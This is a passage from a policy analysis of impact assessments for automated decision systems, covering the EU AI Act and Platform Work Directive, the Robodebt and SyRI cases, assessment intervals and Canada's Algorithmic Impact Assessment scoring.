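| Who must assess? | Any controller whose processing is likely to create a high risk | Public bodies, private providers of public services, and certain deployers in credit and insurance |
| What must they compare automation with? | No named alternative, but the processing must be necessary and proportionate to its purpose | Nothing |
| Who hears about the result? | The data protection authority, if a high risk remains or if it asks | The market surveillance authority, with limited exceptions |
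| Can anyone refuse permission? | The authority can prohibit the processing, and national law may require prior permission for public tasks | Nobody approves the assessment, although authorities can act against an unlawful or dangerous system |

Deployers must comply with Article 27 from 2 December 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment* (November 2026). The original date was August 2026, but an amending regulation delayed key obligations for high-risk systems (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, 2026), so there is no record yet of whether Article 27 assessments change what deployers do.

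The Commission is taking comments on its draft template until 15 January 2027 and is looking for deployers to test it on their own systems. It could draw on *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (Mantelero, 2024), which had already proposed key elements for a template. The draft follows the structure of Article 27. A question about alternatives would fit into the description of the deployer's process, although the law does not require one.

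### Robodebt and the question of suitability

Australia's Robodebt scheme failed at the suitability step. The Department of Human Services designed it to recover supposed welfare overpayments, and the government proposed it as a budget measure in 2015. The system compared people's annual income in tax records with the earnings they had reported for each fortnight on benefits. If the two did not match and the person did not supply other evidence, it spread the annual income evenly across the period of employment, often the whole year, and calculated a debt. A public inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, found that this "income averaging" produced inaccurate results and did not comply with the law on calculating benefits.

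As a simplified example, suppose a student earns A$1,600 a fortnight for 13 fortnights of the year, then earns nothing and claims benefits for the other 13. The benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar she earns above A$300 a fortnight. She reports her income correctly and owes nothing.

Her annual income is 13 × A$1,600 = A$20,800. Averaged over 26 fortnights, this is A$800 per fortnight. The software therefore treats her as having earned A$800 in every fortnight in which she claimed benefits, and calculates an overpayment of:

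13 × 0.5 × (A$800 − A$300) = A$3,250

Another student who really earned A$800 every fortnight, and hid it while claiming benefits for half the year, would have the same annual income and owe this amount. The two students cannot be told apart from the annual figure alone. More computing power or a better model would not have helped, because the data lacked the information needed to calculate the debt.

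Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the inquiry, explained in an article on the tax policy blog Austaxpolicy that averaging effectively assumed stable earnings throughout the year. That is unlikely for people without standard full-time hours, especially students, whose academic year does not coincide with the tax year. These are the kinds of people who move on and off benefits, so the method was least reliable for many of those it targeted.

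Asking a suitability question would have exposed this before the scheme began. Officials could have calculated the debts both ways for a few dozen old cases with complete payslips and compared the results. The same exercise might have revealed a legitimate use for the data. A mismatch between annual and reported income does not prove a debt, but it can be a reason to ask someone for payslips. An automated system's suitability depends on what the deployer does with its output.

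The robodebt scheme ran from July 2015 to November 2019. In that time the Australian government raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*.

### SyRI and the question of balance

The Dutch government's *Systeem Risico Indicatie*, or SyRI, failed at a later step. The system linked records from tax offices, benefit agencies, municipalities and other public bodies to find people who might be committing fraud. It could use 17 categories of data, including work, housing, taxes and debts. The software gave points for each risk indicator, with more for less probable ones, and flagged anyone who scored above a cut-off. After analysts checked the results, the minister could send a "risk report" on a person to the agencies involved and keep it for up to two years.

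Civil society groups and two individuals, joined by a trade union federation, sued the State over SyRI. In February 2020, The Hague District Court declared that the SyRI legislation had no binding effect because it violated Article 8 of the Convention, which protects private life (*SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights*, 2020). The court did not decide whether SyRI took automated decisions within the meaning of the GDPR. It was enough that a risk report significantly affected the person concerned, even though the report alone could not justify a penalty.

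The judges accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim, which nobody disputed. The State put social security fraud at €153 million and welfare fraud at between €500 million and €1 billion. The claimants replied that SyRI projects had not produced results, and that stricter checks on applications would deal with the real problem. The judges found too little evidence that such checks would make SyRI unnecessary, and held that the State did not have to prove beforehand that SyRI worked. OpenGlobalRights' *Landmark judgment from Netherlands on digital welfare states* called it somewhat disappointing that the court accepted fraud detection as a pressing social need, but acknowledged that this was consistent with the discretion the Convention gives governments.

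The legislation failed because of its missing safeguards:

- **Transparency.** The State kept the indicators and the risk model secret, and gave no account of how officials had validated them. Nobody had to tell people that the system had processed their data or that a risk report about them existed.
- **Independent review.** Each agency judged for itself whether a project needed the data it held. Nobody independent examined the combined data before a project started. A steering group gave advice, but the advice was not binding and the group consisted of bodies with an interest in finding fraud.
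- **Impact assessment.** The State relied on one assessment made for the legislation before the GDPR applied. It had not assessed individual projects, although the court knew of only five since the legislation took effect.

Article 35 lets a controller skip its own assessment if a law regulates the specific processing and the legislature already assessed the impact when it adopted that law. The court did not accept this exemption as a defence without further explanation, given how seriously SyRI intruded on private life.

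The judges weighed the aim of fighting fraud against the large amount of data, the secrecy and the effect of a risk report. The State argued that people would change their behaviour to avoid detection if they knew the indicators. The court did not require full publication, but without insight into the model, or other safeguards to compensate for the secrecy, it could not conclude that the intrusion was always proportionate.

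The same uncertainty affected the claim of discrimination. The government had used SyRI only in so-called problem districts, and the judges saw a risk that it would link fraud with low income or an immigrant background. They found that nobody could check whether the State had dealt with this risk, though they did not find that SyRI had made such links. The analysts' check for false positives did not solve the problem, because outsiders could not see the final selection either.

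A deployer cannot assume that a system is proportionate just because a person is involved. Lazcoz and de Hert (2022) argue in *Humans in the GDPR and AIA governance of automated and algorithmic systems* that controllers should use impact assessments to examine human intervention before introducing it and throughout the system's life. For SyRI, that would have meant recording what the analysts could see, how many flags they rejected and whether independent checkers agreed with their decisions.

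### Does a deployer merely approve its own decision?

Critics can argue that self-assessment just confirms a decision the deployer has already made. By the time a deployer assesses necessity, it may have signed a contract, announced savings and moved staff to other work. The managers who chose the system also choose its stated purpose, the alternatives and the evidence. Article 27 makes this more likely because it requires the assessment only before deployment, and deployment can come long after the purchase.

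Assessing risk also leaves much to judgement. Kokoulina, in *Challenges in Digital Compliance*, points out that the AI Act defines risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm but does not define harm. She describes identifying such risks as in many respects a normative exercise, which leaves open who should make the judgement. A lender and a refused applicant may agree that 5% of good borrowers are refused and still disagree about whether that is a serious harm.

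The Robodebt case supports the critics. In 2014, government lawyers advised that averaging might not be consistent with social security law, but the scheme went ahead. An official form with a question about suitability might have produced the same warning and the same result. Answering such a question can reveal a flaw, but somebody still has to be willing or obliged to act on the answer.

Defenders of self-assessment can reasonably reply that a deployer knows its own service better than any regulator, and will take more care if other people can challenge its reasons. Publication, consultation and court review can all allow such challenges, but current law provides each only in part.

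**Publication** lets journalists, competitors and affected people check for errors. Kokoulina notes that neither the GDPR nor the AI Act requires deployers to publish the assessments themselves. The AI Act does require public authorities to put a summary of the findings in an EU database, with exceptions for areas such as policing, but private lenders and insurers have no such duty. Canada publishes the results of its assessments for federal agencies, so publication is feasible at least in government. If full publication would reveal trade secrets or help fraudsters, a deployer could publish the system's purpose, alternatives and error rates and show the rest to an independent reviewer.

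**Consultation** can supply facts that managers lack. A few students with casual jobs could have explained what was wrong with income averaging. But the GDPR requires consultation only "where appropriate", which lets the controller decide, and Article 27 does not expressly require any. According to CADE's *ECNL and the Danish Institute for Human Rights publish guide*, a guide from the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law and the Danish Institute for Human Rights is meant to make the new assessments more than a formal exercise. Its advice is voluntary, so it will mainly help deployers that already want to do the assessments properly.

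Court review has the most force, as the Dutch SyRI case shows. The State's failure to explain itself counted against it, which gives other governments a reason to keep proper records. But the judgment came six years after the legislation took effect and almost two years after the claimants sued. The claimants also had the support of several organisations and a trade union, which few people refused a loan would have. The European Convention on Human Rights directly binds states, not private lenders, so an applicant would usually need to sue a private lender under the GDPR or discrimination law.

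Reviewing individual cases may not stop a faulty system. An Australian tribunal repeatedly rejected the income averaging used in the Robodebt scheme, yet the scheme continued until 2019, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. The people who won had their own debts reconsidered, while the department kept using the method on others. Outside supervision was not reliable either. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) reports that the royal commission also criticised the privacy regulator and the Commonwealth Ombudsman.

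On balance, the objection is strongest against private deployers, whose assessments may never reach the public or a court. It is weaker against public bodies, though a court can still rule too late. An independent body with the power to refuse permission would be more effective than a notification that nobody has to answer, but it would delay useful services and could become a formality if understaffed. Prior permission is easiest to justify for systems that could cause serious harm before anyone noticed, such as software that stops benefits or raises debts against people with no savings.

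### A duty to choose less harmful designs

Even an honest and public assessment can leave the deployer free to choose a worse design. US environmental law has the same limitation. Federal agencies must study alternatives to a project that would significantly affect the environment, but the Supreme Court held in 1989 that the law did not require them to choose the least harmful one. A substantive duty would require the deployer to adopt the less harmful design unless it had a good reason not to.

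Suppose the lender receives 10,000 applications a year. If software decides all of them, it wrongly refuses 500 people. If loan officers decide the 1,500 borderline cases, spending 20 minutes on each, the number falls to 350. Their work takes 500 hours and costs €20,000 at €40 an hour, or about €133 for each wrongful refusal avoided. The lender could record these figures and still automate every decision if its only duty were to assess the risk, but a substantive duty would require it to use the officers or show why €20,000 was too much.

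Some laws already work partly this way. The GDPR requires controllers to build data protection into the design of their systems, taking account of cost and the state of the art. This can oblige a lender to use less data, but it is less clear that it obliges the lender to pay loan officers. In US employment law, an employer can be liable if its selection method disproportionately excludes a protected group and it refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative that excludes fewer people. That comes closer to a duty to choose, but it covers only discrimination, and the person suing has to identify the alternative.

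In *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Katyal proposes "human impact statements" for AI, alongside codes of conduct and protection for whistleblowers. She looks to private companies because she considers legislators reluctant to act. A company could use such a statement to commit to changing a harmful design. But a voluntary commitment is weakest when the less harmful design costs the most, and a legal duty would make the most difference in those cases.

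The case for a legal duty is stronger for software than for many other services because alternatives can be cheap to test. Developers can often train several models that predict repayment about equally well but refuse different people. If one wrongly refuses fewer disabled applicants at no extra cost, there seems to be little reason to let a lender ignore it.

Designs can be hard to compare because they sometimes differ in more than one respect. A third design might read applicants' bank transactions and reduce wrongful refusals to 300 without any extra staff, but it would also let the lender see applicants' payments to pharmacies, churches and trade unions. Some applicants would accept that in return for a better chance of a loan, while others would rather risk a refusal. A regulator that ordered the lender to choose the "least harmful" design would have to decide how much privacy applicants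 should give up to reduce wrongful refusals.

An open-ended duty could also force small firms to keep searching for a slightly better model. A narrower duty would require deployers to test a reasonable number of alternatives and adopt one that clearly reduced serious harm, performed about as well and did not cost much more. The deployer would have to justify any refusal to do so, because it has data that the applicant lacks. This duty would still restrict services, so a government would need evidence that deployers were not using better designs and that publishing their assessments would not be enough to change their choices.

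## How does a recurring risk assessment work?

A deployer that compares several designs before launch and picks the least harmful one is still relying on a forecast. A recurring risk assessment compares that forecast with the system's actual effects on people. The steps are much the same for every kind of automated decision. Laws differ more on what triggers a new assessment and what a deployer must do about a bad result.

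### One cycle at a delivery platform

Suppose a food delivery platform has 6,000 couriers in one country. Some couriers let other people work under their names, so the platform's software looks for signs of shared accounts, such as unusual delivery times, and recommends suspensions. An employee makes the final decision, as required by the European Union's Platform Work Directive (*Directive (EU) 2024/2831 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2024). But the employee confirms nearly every recommendation within seconds, so in practice the software determines the outcome. The platform suspends 720 couriers a year. These figures are illustrative.

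The platform first has to define which decisions it will assess. A fair scope would include temporary suspensions and any loss of shifts that follows a low score, because even a five-day suspension can cost a courier the week's rent. The platform might prefer to leave out suspensions because an employee signs them, or to count only permanent ones.

The assessors then gather outcomes and complaints. They need to know whom the platform suspended and for how long, what evidence the software used, who asked for a review and which accounts the platform restored. They can find this out only if someone kept the records. The AI Act will require deployers of high-risk systems to keep the logs they control for at least six months. A platform that deletes its logs after six months cannot properly examine two years of decisions.

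Restored accounts can be an early sign that an automated system is deactivating workers wrongly. In a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas, nearly a third said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of those were later cleared of wrongdoing (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*). The true share of wrongful deactivations could be lower, because workers with a grievance may have been more willing to answer, or higher, because some who had done nothing wrong may never have obtained a review.

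Many people never complain, so the assessors also need a random sample. Suppose an independent checker reads the full files of 100 suspended couriers over 50 and 100 younger ones.

| | Couriers over 50 | Younger couriers |
|---|---|---|
| Active couriers | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Suspended in a year | 200 | 520 |
| Wrongful suspensions in a sample of 100 | 30 | 10 |
| Estimated wrongful suspensions in the year | 60 | 52 |
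| Share of active couriers wrongly suspended | 6% | about 1% |

About 16% of all suspensions are wrong, but the error rate is much higher for older couriers. An older courier is about twice as likely as a younger one to be suspended, and nearly six times as likely to be suspended wrongly. One possible reason is that the software treats slow deliveries as a sign that somebody else is using the account. If the checker had sampled only ten files from each group, they might have found three errors among older couriers and one among younger couriers, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

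The platform knows its couriers' ages, but it may not know their ethnic origin. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act, allows deployers to process sensitive personal data to detect and correct bias, but only if this is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work. The amendment does not oblige them to look for bias. The Platform Work Directive prohibits platforms from using their automated systems to infer a worker's ethnic origin or migration status. A voluntary survey run by a trade union could supply some of the missing information, though perhaps too few couriers would respond.

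Some faults do not show up as errors. Simet and Bacciarelli describe a 2020 ruling by a court in Bologna that Deliveroo's system had unlawfully reduced workers' access to shifts after they missed work, even if they had been ill or on strike. An assessor who checked only whether the software had applied its rule correctly might have found nothing wrong, because the rule itself was the problem. Assessors therefore also have to ask how each rule affects people who had a good reason for their behaviour.

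They then judge the results against a threshold, which the platform should set before anyone sees the results. Otherwise, a platform that finds 16% of its suspensions wrong can decide that anything under 20% is acceptable. Article 9 of the AI Act likewise requires testing against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that the developer has defined in advance. The delivery platform might decide that no more than 5% of suspensions may be wrong, and that no age group may face more than one and a half times another's risk of a wrongful suspension. Its results exceed both limits. Meeting such limits would not excuse a suspension that broke a courier's legal rights.

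The platform now has to correct both the system and its past decisions. It could stop treating slow deliveries as evidence, test the new version on old cases, and pause the recommendations until it has the results. It should also reopen other suspensions that relied on delivery times. The checker found 40 wrongful suspensions among the 200 files, and the estimate for the whole year is 112, so about 72 more couriers may have lost work without anyone examining their cases.

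The report should give the sample size, the thresholds, the failures and the date by which the platform will correct them. It should go to people who can challenge it, such as the couriers' representatives and the authority. When an assessment finds failures like these, the next one should take place a few months after the new version starts, even if the law allows the platform to wait two years.

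### The calendar, a change or continuous monitoring

A deployer can start a new assessment on a fixed date, after a change in the system or its use, or when continuous monitoring shows a problem.

A fixed date catches slow shifts, but under a two-year schedule a faulty update could go unnoticed for almost two years.

Reassessing after a change closes much of this gap, but only if somebody notices the change and considers it important. A software supplier may update its model without telling the platform. The platform might also start delivering groceries, which takes longer, without realising that this affects software designed to detect account sharing.

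Article 35(11) of the GDPR relies on this trigger. It sets no fixed interval, but where necessary, and at least when the risk changes, the controller must review whether the processing still follows its impact assessment. The duty is partly circular, because a controller may need to reassess the system to discover that the risk has changed. The review is also narrow, because it only compares the processing with the existing assessment. If that assessment never considered age, a platform could do everything it promised and still wrongly suspend older couriers.

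California's privacy agency, the CPPA (2026), requires a business to assess the risks before it starts using automated technology for significant decisions about people, and to review the assessment at least every three years. After a material change, the business must update the assessment as soon as feasible and within 45 days at most. A change is material if it creates new harms to privacy, makes known ones more likely or more serious, or weakens a safeguard. These harms include discrimination and lost economic opportunities.

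Under the California rule, complaints from many people about the risks can also count as a material change, so the rule can apply even if the business hasn't noticed what changed. A business that never analyses its complaints could still miss this signal.

The rules took effect on 1 January 2026, according to The National Law Review. Businesses that started such processing before then have until 31 December 2027 to complete their first assessment. By 1 April 2028, they must send the agency information about the assessments they carried out in 2026 and 2027. An executive must attest, under penalty of perjury, that the business has completed the assessments. The business must submit details such as the number of assessments and the types of data involved, but it does not have to submit its findings. The agency or the state's Attorney General can demand the full reports at any time, and the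 business must provide them within 30 days.

The AI Act relies more on continuous monitoring. Article 9 requires a risk management process that is regularly reviewed and updated throughout the life of a high-risk system. Article 72 requires the provider, the company that develops the system or has it developed under its own name, to collect and analyse data on how the system performs after it goes on sale, to check that it still complies. The law firm Cobalt says this monitoring needs resources continuously. Neither article sets an interval in months or years. High-risk rules for areas such as hiring and credit apply from 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025).

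These two duties fall on providers, but deployers usually see how the systems affect people. A company that sells scoring software to 30 platforms may not know which couriers successfully appealed. The AI Act therefore also requires deployers to monitor the systems they use and, where relevant, to inform the provider. A platform that builds its own software is both provider and deployer, so this information doesn't have to pass between companies.

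Monitoring can detect faults quickly, but only in large enough groups. If older couriers faced the same risk as younger ones, the platform would suspend about nine of its 1,000 older couriers a month. It suspends about 17, and monthly counts would probably reveal the difference within a month or two. In a group of 100 couriers, the same fault would raise suspensions from about one a month to nearly two, and it could take a year to distinguish that increase from chance.

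Monitoring that only detects changes misses faults that were there from the start. It also cannot measure outcomes that nobody records, such as whether a suspended courier would have gone on working honestly. These are reasons to keep a fixed date for the next assessment even if a platform has good monitoring, so that somebody regularly asks what the monitoring fails to measure.

| Law | Who must assess? | Fixed interval | After a change | Between assessments |
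|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 35(11) | Controller | None | Review at least when the risk changes | No separate monitoring duty in this paragraph |
| AI Act, Articles 9 and 72 | Provider of a high-risk system | Regular review, without a stated number of months | Updates as part of the continuous process | Collection and analysis of performance data |
| California's regulations | Business | Every three years | Update within 45 days | Numerous complaints can count as a change |
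| Platform Work Directive, Article 10 | Platform | Every two years | No express duty to repeat the evaluation | Continuing oversight |

### The Platform Work Directive's two-year evaluation

Article 10 of the Platform Work Directive covers systems that take or support decisions significantly affecting people's work. A platform therefore cannot avoid the duty by having an employee confirm the software's recommendations. The directive also applies to platforms based outside the EU if people perform the work inside it.

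Platforms must oversee these systems continuously. At least every two years, they must also evaluate how individual decisions affect people, including their working conditions and equal treatment at work. A description of how the model works would not be enough, because the evaluation is about what happened to couriers.

The platform must involve workers' representatives in the evaluation, which is stricter than the GDPR's duty to seek people's views "where appropriate". But the directive does not define involvement, so a platform might show the representatives a finished draft and ask for comments. They could contribute much more by helping to choose which decisions and groups to test, since couriers may already know, for example, that the software penalises slow deliveries.

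The directive also lets representatives call on an expert when the platform consults them about a new system or a substantial change. A platform with more than 250 workers in the country must pay for the expert if the cost is proportionate. The directive does not expressly extend this right to the evaluation every two years, where representatives may need as much help with the statistics.

The evaluation covers decisions about self-employed couriers, but organisations that represent only self-employed people have a right to see its results, not to take part in it. This matters because, according to *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026), platforms typically treat the people who work through them as freelancers. If a platform has no employee representatives, nobody may be able to exercise the right to take part.

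A platform must have enough staff to carry out the oversight and evaluation, though the directive does not specify a number. These staff must have the competence, training and authority to do the work, including the authority to override automated decisions. The platform may not dismiss or discipline them for doing it. This protection matters because managers are likely to dislike an evaluator who recommends switching off a profitable system.

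The platform must send information on the evaluation to workers' representatives, and to individual workers and the authorities if they ask. This article does not require publication, so researchers and customers have no right under it to see the results.

If the platform finds a high risk of discrimination at work, or finds that individual decisions have infringed someone's rights, it must take the steps necessary to avoid such decisions in the future. Where appropriate, these include changing the system or ending its use, so the platform does not automatically have to stop using it. The directive does not say how large a difference between groups makes the risk of discrimination high. A sixfold difference in wrongful suspensions would be hard to defend, but a difference of 20% could lead to a long dispute.

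Another article covers past decisions and gives platforms two weeks from an unlawful decision to rectify it, but an evaluation may reveal the infringement only a year later. If the platform can no longer rectify the decision, it has to offer adequate compensation.

The directive does not expressly require a new evaluation when the system changes. Platforms must inform workers before changes that affect their working conditions, and consult workers' representatives on decisions likely to lead to substantial changes. But the directive also classifies this use of personal data as high-risk under the GDPR, so platforms must carry out an impact assessment and review it when the risk changes. Together, the two laws cover both slow and sudden changes.

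Data protection authorities enforce the data protection side of these duties. They can impose fines under the higher of the GDPR's two tiers, up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is greater.

### Which states met the deadline?

Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and only four did so, according to Stawiska (2026). Haász names them as Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia. Simet and Bacciarelli, writing the day before the deadline, counted three, omitting Lithuania.

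Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had implemented parts of the directive, while Malta and Cyprus already had laws giving platform workers an employment status. A law on employment status does not by itself require a platform to evaluate its software, so these partial measures may not include Article 10. About ten other states had finished consultations or published plans. According to Simet and Bacciarelli, eight states, including Germany and Denmark, had not published draft legislation, and France's labour minister had said France would be late.

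The delay matters because a directive does not by itself impose duties on private companies. A courier in Germany cannot yet sue a platform just for failing to carry out the two-year evaluation, although the GDPR already applies. The European Commission urged governments on the day of the deadline to act swiftly, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026). The Commission can also take late states to the Court of Justice, which fined Germany €34 million in 2025 for transposing a whistleblower directive late.

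Even the four punctual states may have gaps in their laws, as most states did with the Proportionality Test Directive.

It will take several years to learn whether the evaluations work. A platform that counts two years from the deadline can complete its first evaluation as late as December 2028. The Commission must review the directive by 2 December 2029. By then, many platforms may have completed only one evaluation, and platforms in states that missed the deadline may have completed none.

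### How long should the interval be?

New York City requires audits of hiring software every year, and the Digital Services Act requires yearly assessments of very large platforms. In California, the interval is three years. A suitable interval depends on how many decisions a system makes, how quickly conditions change, how serious the errors are and whether anyone can undo them.

The number of decisions a fault can affect is roughly:

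decisions per month × share the fault makes wrong × (months until the next assessment + months needed to correct it)

The delivery platform suspends 60 couriers a month. Suppose a fault makes 7% of these suspensions wrong, or 4.2 a month. The platform also calculates the pay for 600,000 deliveries a month, and another fault makes the pay for 1% of them €0.40 too low. Each fault starts just after an assessment, nobody notices it before the next one, and the platform then needs two months to correct it.

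| Interval | Wrongful suspensions | Underpaid deliveries |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 21 | 30,000 |
| 12 months | 59 | 84,000 |
| 24 months | 109 | 156,000 |
| 36 months | 160 | 228,000 |

These are worst cases. If a fault is equally likely to start at any time, it will last on average for half the interval plus the two months. With a two-year interval, it would cause an average of about 59 wrongful suspensions or 84,000 underpaid deliveries.

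The pay fault affects far more decisions, but its total cost over the 26 months is €62,400, and the platform can use its records to repay almost all of it. The platform cannot fully compensate a courier who missed the rent and lost a flat after a wrongful suspension. Suspensions may therefore need more frequent assessment, even though there are far fewer of them. An automatic check of each payment against the agreed rate could find the pay fault within days.

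A simple model brings these factors together. Let *C* be the cost of one assessment, *f* the number of new faults a year, *h* the harm that a fault causes each year until somebody finds it, and *T* the interval in years. The platform spends *C*/*T* a year on assessments. A fault lasts on average for half the interval, so undetected faults cause harm of *f* × *h* × *T*/2 a year. The total is lowest when:

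*T* = √(2*C* / (*f* × *h*))

Suppose an assessment costs €25,000, a new fault appears every two years on average, and each fault causes 50 wrongful suspensions a year, each doing €2,000 of harm. Then *f* is 0.5, *h* is €100,000, and the best interval is one year. At that interval, assessments and undetected faults would together cost €50,000 a year, compared with €62,500 at two years and about €83,300 at three.

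Higher volume and greater severity both increase *h*. Rapid change, such as a supplier updating its model every month, increases *f*. If the platform can reverse an error completely, only the harm suffered in the meantime counts. Because of the square root, a platform with four times as many suspensions should assess them twice as often. One with a quarter as many could wait two years between assessments.

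The model rests on the optimistic assumption that every assessment finds every fault. If assessments often miss faults, improving them may do more good than repeating them. The model also puts a price on losing a livelihood and compares it with the cost of an assessment. Many people would reject that comparison if the fault involved discrimination. In that case, a regulator could decide how many people a fault may affect before somebody finds it, and use the first formula to calculate the longest acceptable interval between assessments.

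Another reason not to leave the interval entirely to the platform is that it pays for the assessments, while couriers bear most of the harm from an undetected fault. If the platform bore only a quarter of that harm, through compensation and lost business, its cheapest interval would be two years instead of one. A legal maximum can correct this, but a single maximum for every platform will be too long for some and unnecessarily short for others.

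## How can the duties be scaled to risk, and what do they cost?

A regulator that doesn't want to set the same maximum interval between assessments for every system needs a way to tell risky systems from harmless ones. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which checks how EU institutions handle personal data, recommends more formal and robust oversight for high-risk processing and allows lighter approaches elsewhere (EDPS (2026)). Few people dispute this principle, but it doesn't specify who should sort the systems or how. Canada's federal government has departments score each system with a questionnaire, while the EU's AI Act lists risky uses.

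### Canada's scoring formula

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making applies to systems that federal departments developed or bought after 1 April 2020, and to older ones they have since modified significantly. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the directive covers about 97 institutions. It does not cover the Canada Revenue Agency because of the agency's founding law. The directive applies even when an officer makes the final decision and the software only provides a score, a summary or a recommendation.

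Private companies have no equivalent duty. A bill that would have made businesses assess and reduce the risks of their AI systems lapsed when Parliament was prorogued in January 2025 (*SCITUS*, 2026).

Before using a system, a department completes an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a form that calculates one of four impact levels. The October 2025 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* works as follows:

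1. The department answers 65 questions about risk, which give a raw impact score of up to 169 points. Questions about data are worth up to 55 points, the impact on people 52, the project 22, the system 17, the algorithm 15 and the type of decision 8.
2. It answers 41 questions about mitigation, such as consultation, audit trails and privacy safeguards. These are worth up to 75 points.
3. If the mitigation score is at least 80% of the maximum, which is 60 points, the department deducts 15% from the raw score. Below 60 points, it deducts nothing.
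4. It divides the result by 169. A project with up to 25% is at Level I (little or no impact), 26% to 50% is Level II (moderate), 51% to 75% is Level III (high), and anything above that is Level IV (very high).

With a raw score *R* and a mitigation score *M*, the percentage is *R*/169 if *M* is below 60, and 0.85 × *R*/169 otherwise.

The department completes the form at the start of the design phase and again before launch to check that the first answers describe the system it built. It then publishes the final version.

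### What each level requires

The higher the level, the more the department has to do. These are the main differences in the 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*:

| Requirement | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person in individual decisions | Not required | Not required | Takes part at specific points and makes the final decision | As Level III |
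| Peer review | None | One expert | One expert | Two experts |
| Notice to clients | None | Plain-language notice | Notice and a published description of the system | As Level III |
| Staff training | None | Documentation | Documentation and courses | Recurring courses, with a check that staff complete them |
| Approval | None | None | Head of the department | Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

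The government amended the directive on 24 June 2025. The Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* describes the changes as more transparency, stronger accountability for senior officials, and better testing and monitoring. Existing systems had until 24 June 2026 to comply, according to *SCITUS*.

The draft of these amendments, the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), kept the division between Levels II and III, so a person would still make the final decision at Levels III and IV. At Levels I and II the system could still decide alone, but people would take part in quality assurance and be able to override it. The draft also introduced notice, training and approval by an assistant deputy minister at Level I, and required departments to record complaints and overrides and use them to correct faults. *Law at the Speed of AI*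 (2026) describes the same requirement for a human final decision at Levels III and IV, though it cites the 2023 text.

At every level, departments must test for bias, monitor outcomes on a schedule and tell people how to challenge a decision. They must also review, approve and update the impact assessment on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change. The directive sets no interval, so each department chooses its own. The Secretariat suggests more frequent reviews for systems that handle many cases, affect many people, operate in a fast-changing environment or fall into Level III or IV. The same factors shortened the best interval in the delivery platform's case.

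The scope guide also indicates that using a system on a different group of clients or upgrading its analytical functions counts as a significant change. Security patches do not count, and retraining a model counts only if it significantly affects how the system works. The retraining rule needs care because a retrained model can refuse different people while performing the same function.

### A difference of one point

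Suppose a department uses software to decide 40,000 small grant applications a year, and the system has a raw score of 90. That is 53% of the maximum of 169, which puts the system at Level III. If the system has 60 mitigation points, the department deducts 15% from the raw score, which lowers it to 76.5, or 45%, and moves the system to Level II. With 59 points, the system stays at Level III, and an officer must make every final decision.

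If an officer needs 15 minutes for each application, the difference is 10,000 hours of work a year, or C$500,000 at C$50 an hour. If the software wrongly refused 1,200 people a year and officers caught half of these errors, a single point would also determine whether 600 people got their grants.

The deduction changes the level only for projects within certain ranges:

| Level before the deduction | Raw scores that drop one level | Level after the deduction |
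|---|---|---|
| II | 44 to 49 | I |
| III | 87 to 99 | II |
| IV | 129 to 149 | III |

A department with a raw score of 110 stays at Level III however many safeguards it adds, so the formula gives it no reason to add them. A department with a score of 90 has a strong reason to reach the 60 mitigation points needed for the deduction, because the deduction would lower its level. It can earn the last point with the cheapest safeguard available. The 37 mitigation questions outside consultation are worth 65 points in total, so a department could qualify for the deduction without consulting anyone.

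The threshold can also change. By late May 2026 the maximum mitigation score had risen to 77, which put the 80% threshold at 61.6 points. A project with 60 or 61 points would lose its deduction at the next assessment even if nobody had changed the system.

A gradual deduction would move the jump in duties but not remove it, because the duty itself is all or nothing. If each mitigation point earned an equal share of the 15% deduction, the grant system would cross from Level III to Level II at about 31 points instead of 60. A regulator could instead make the share of refusals that officers decide rise with the score, for example from 10% at a score of 40% to all of them at 60%. If the deduction were also gradual, one mitigation point would change that share for the grant system by about half a percentage point. But two people refused by the same program could then be treated differently, which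 is harder to explain to them than a rule that applies to everyone.

### What the score leaves out

The formula adds up many kinds of risk, so a low score in one area can offset a high score in another. A system that scored the maximum 60 points for impact and type of decision, and nothing elsewhere, would reach only 36% and fall into Level II. A real system with such severe effects would probably have other risks too, but it would need another 27 points from its data, algorithm and project features before a person had to make the final decision. The directive describes Level IV decisions as often having irreversible and perpetual effects, and Level II decisions as having effects that are likely reversible. The score and the description can therefore indicate different levels.

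Another problem is that the Secretariat tells departments to select the lowest-scoring option when they do not know an answer. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because a department gets no credit for a safeguard it cannot confirm, but for risk questions it can understate the risk. If the department with the grant system cannot answer two risk questions that would have added three points each, its raw score falls from 90 to 84. That is just under 50%, so the system reaches Level II without a single safeguard.

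The instruction has a practical reason at the design stage, when a department may not yet know what data it will use and treating every gap as a serious risk could exaggerate the risk level of most projects. That reason is much weaker just before launch. A better rule for the final assessment would be to score an unknown risk at its highest value, which would give the department a reason to find out the actual risk.

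### Do publication and peer review prevent abuse?

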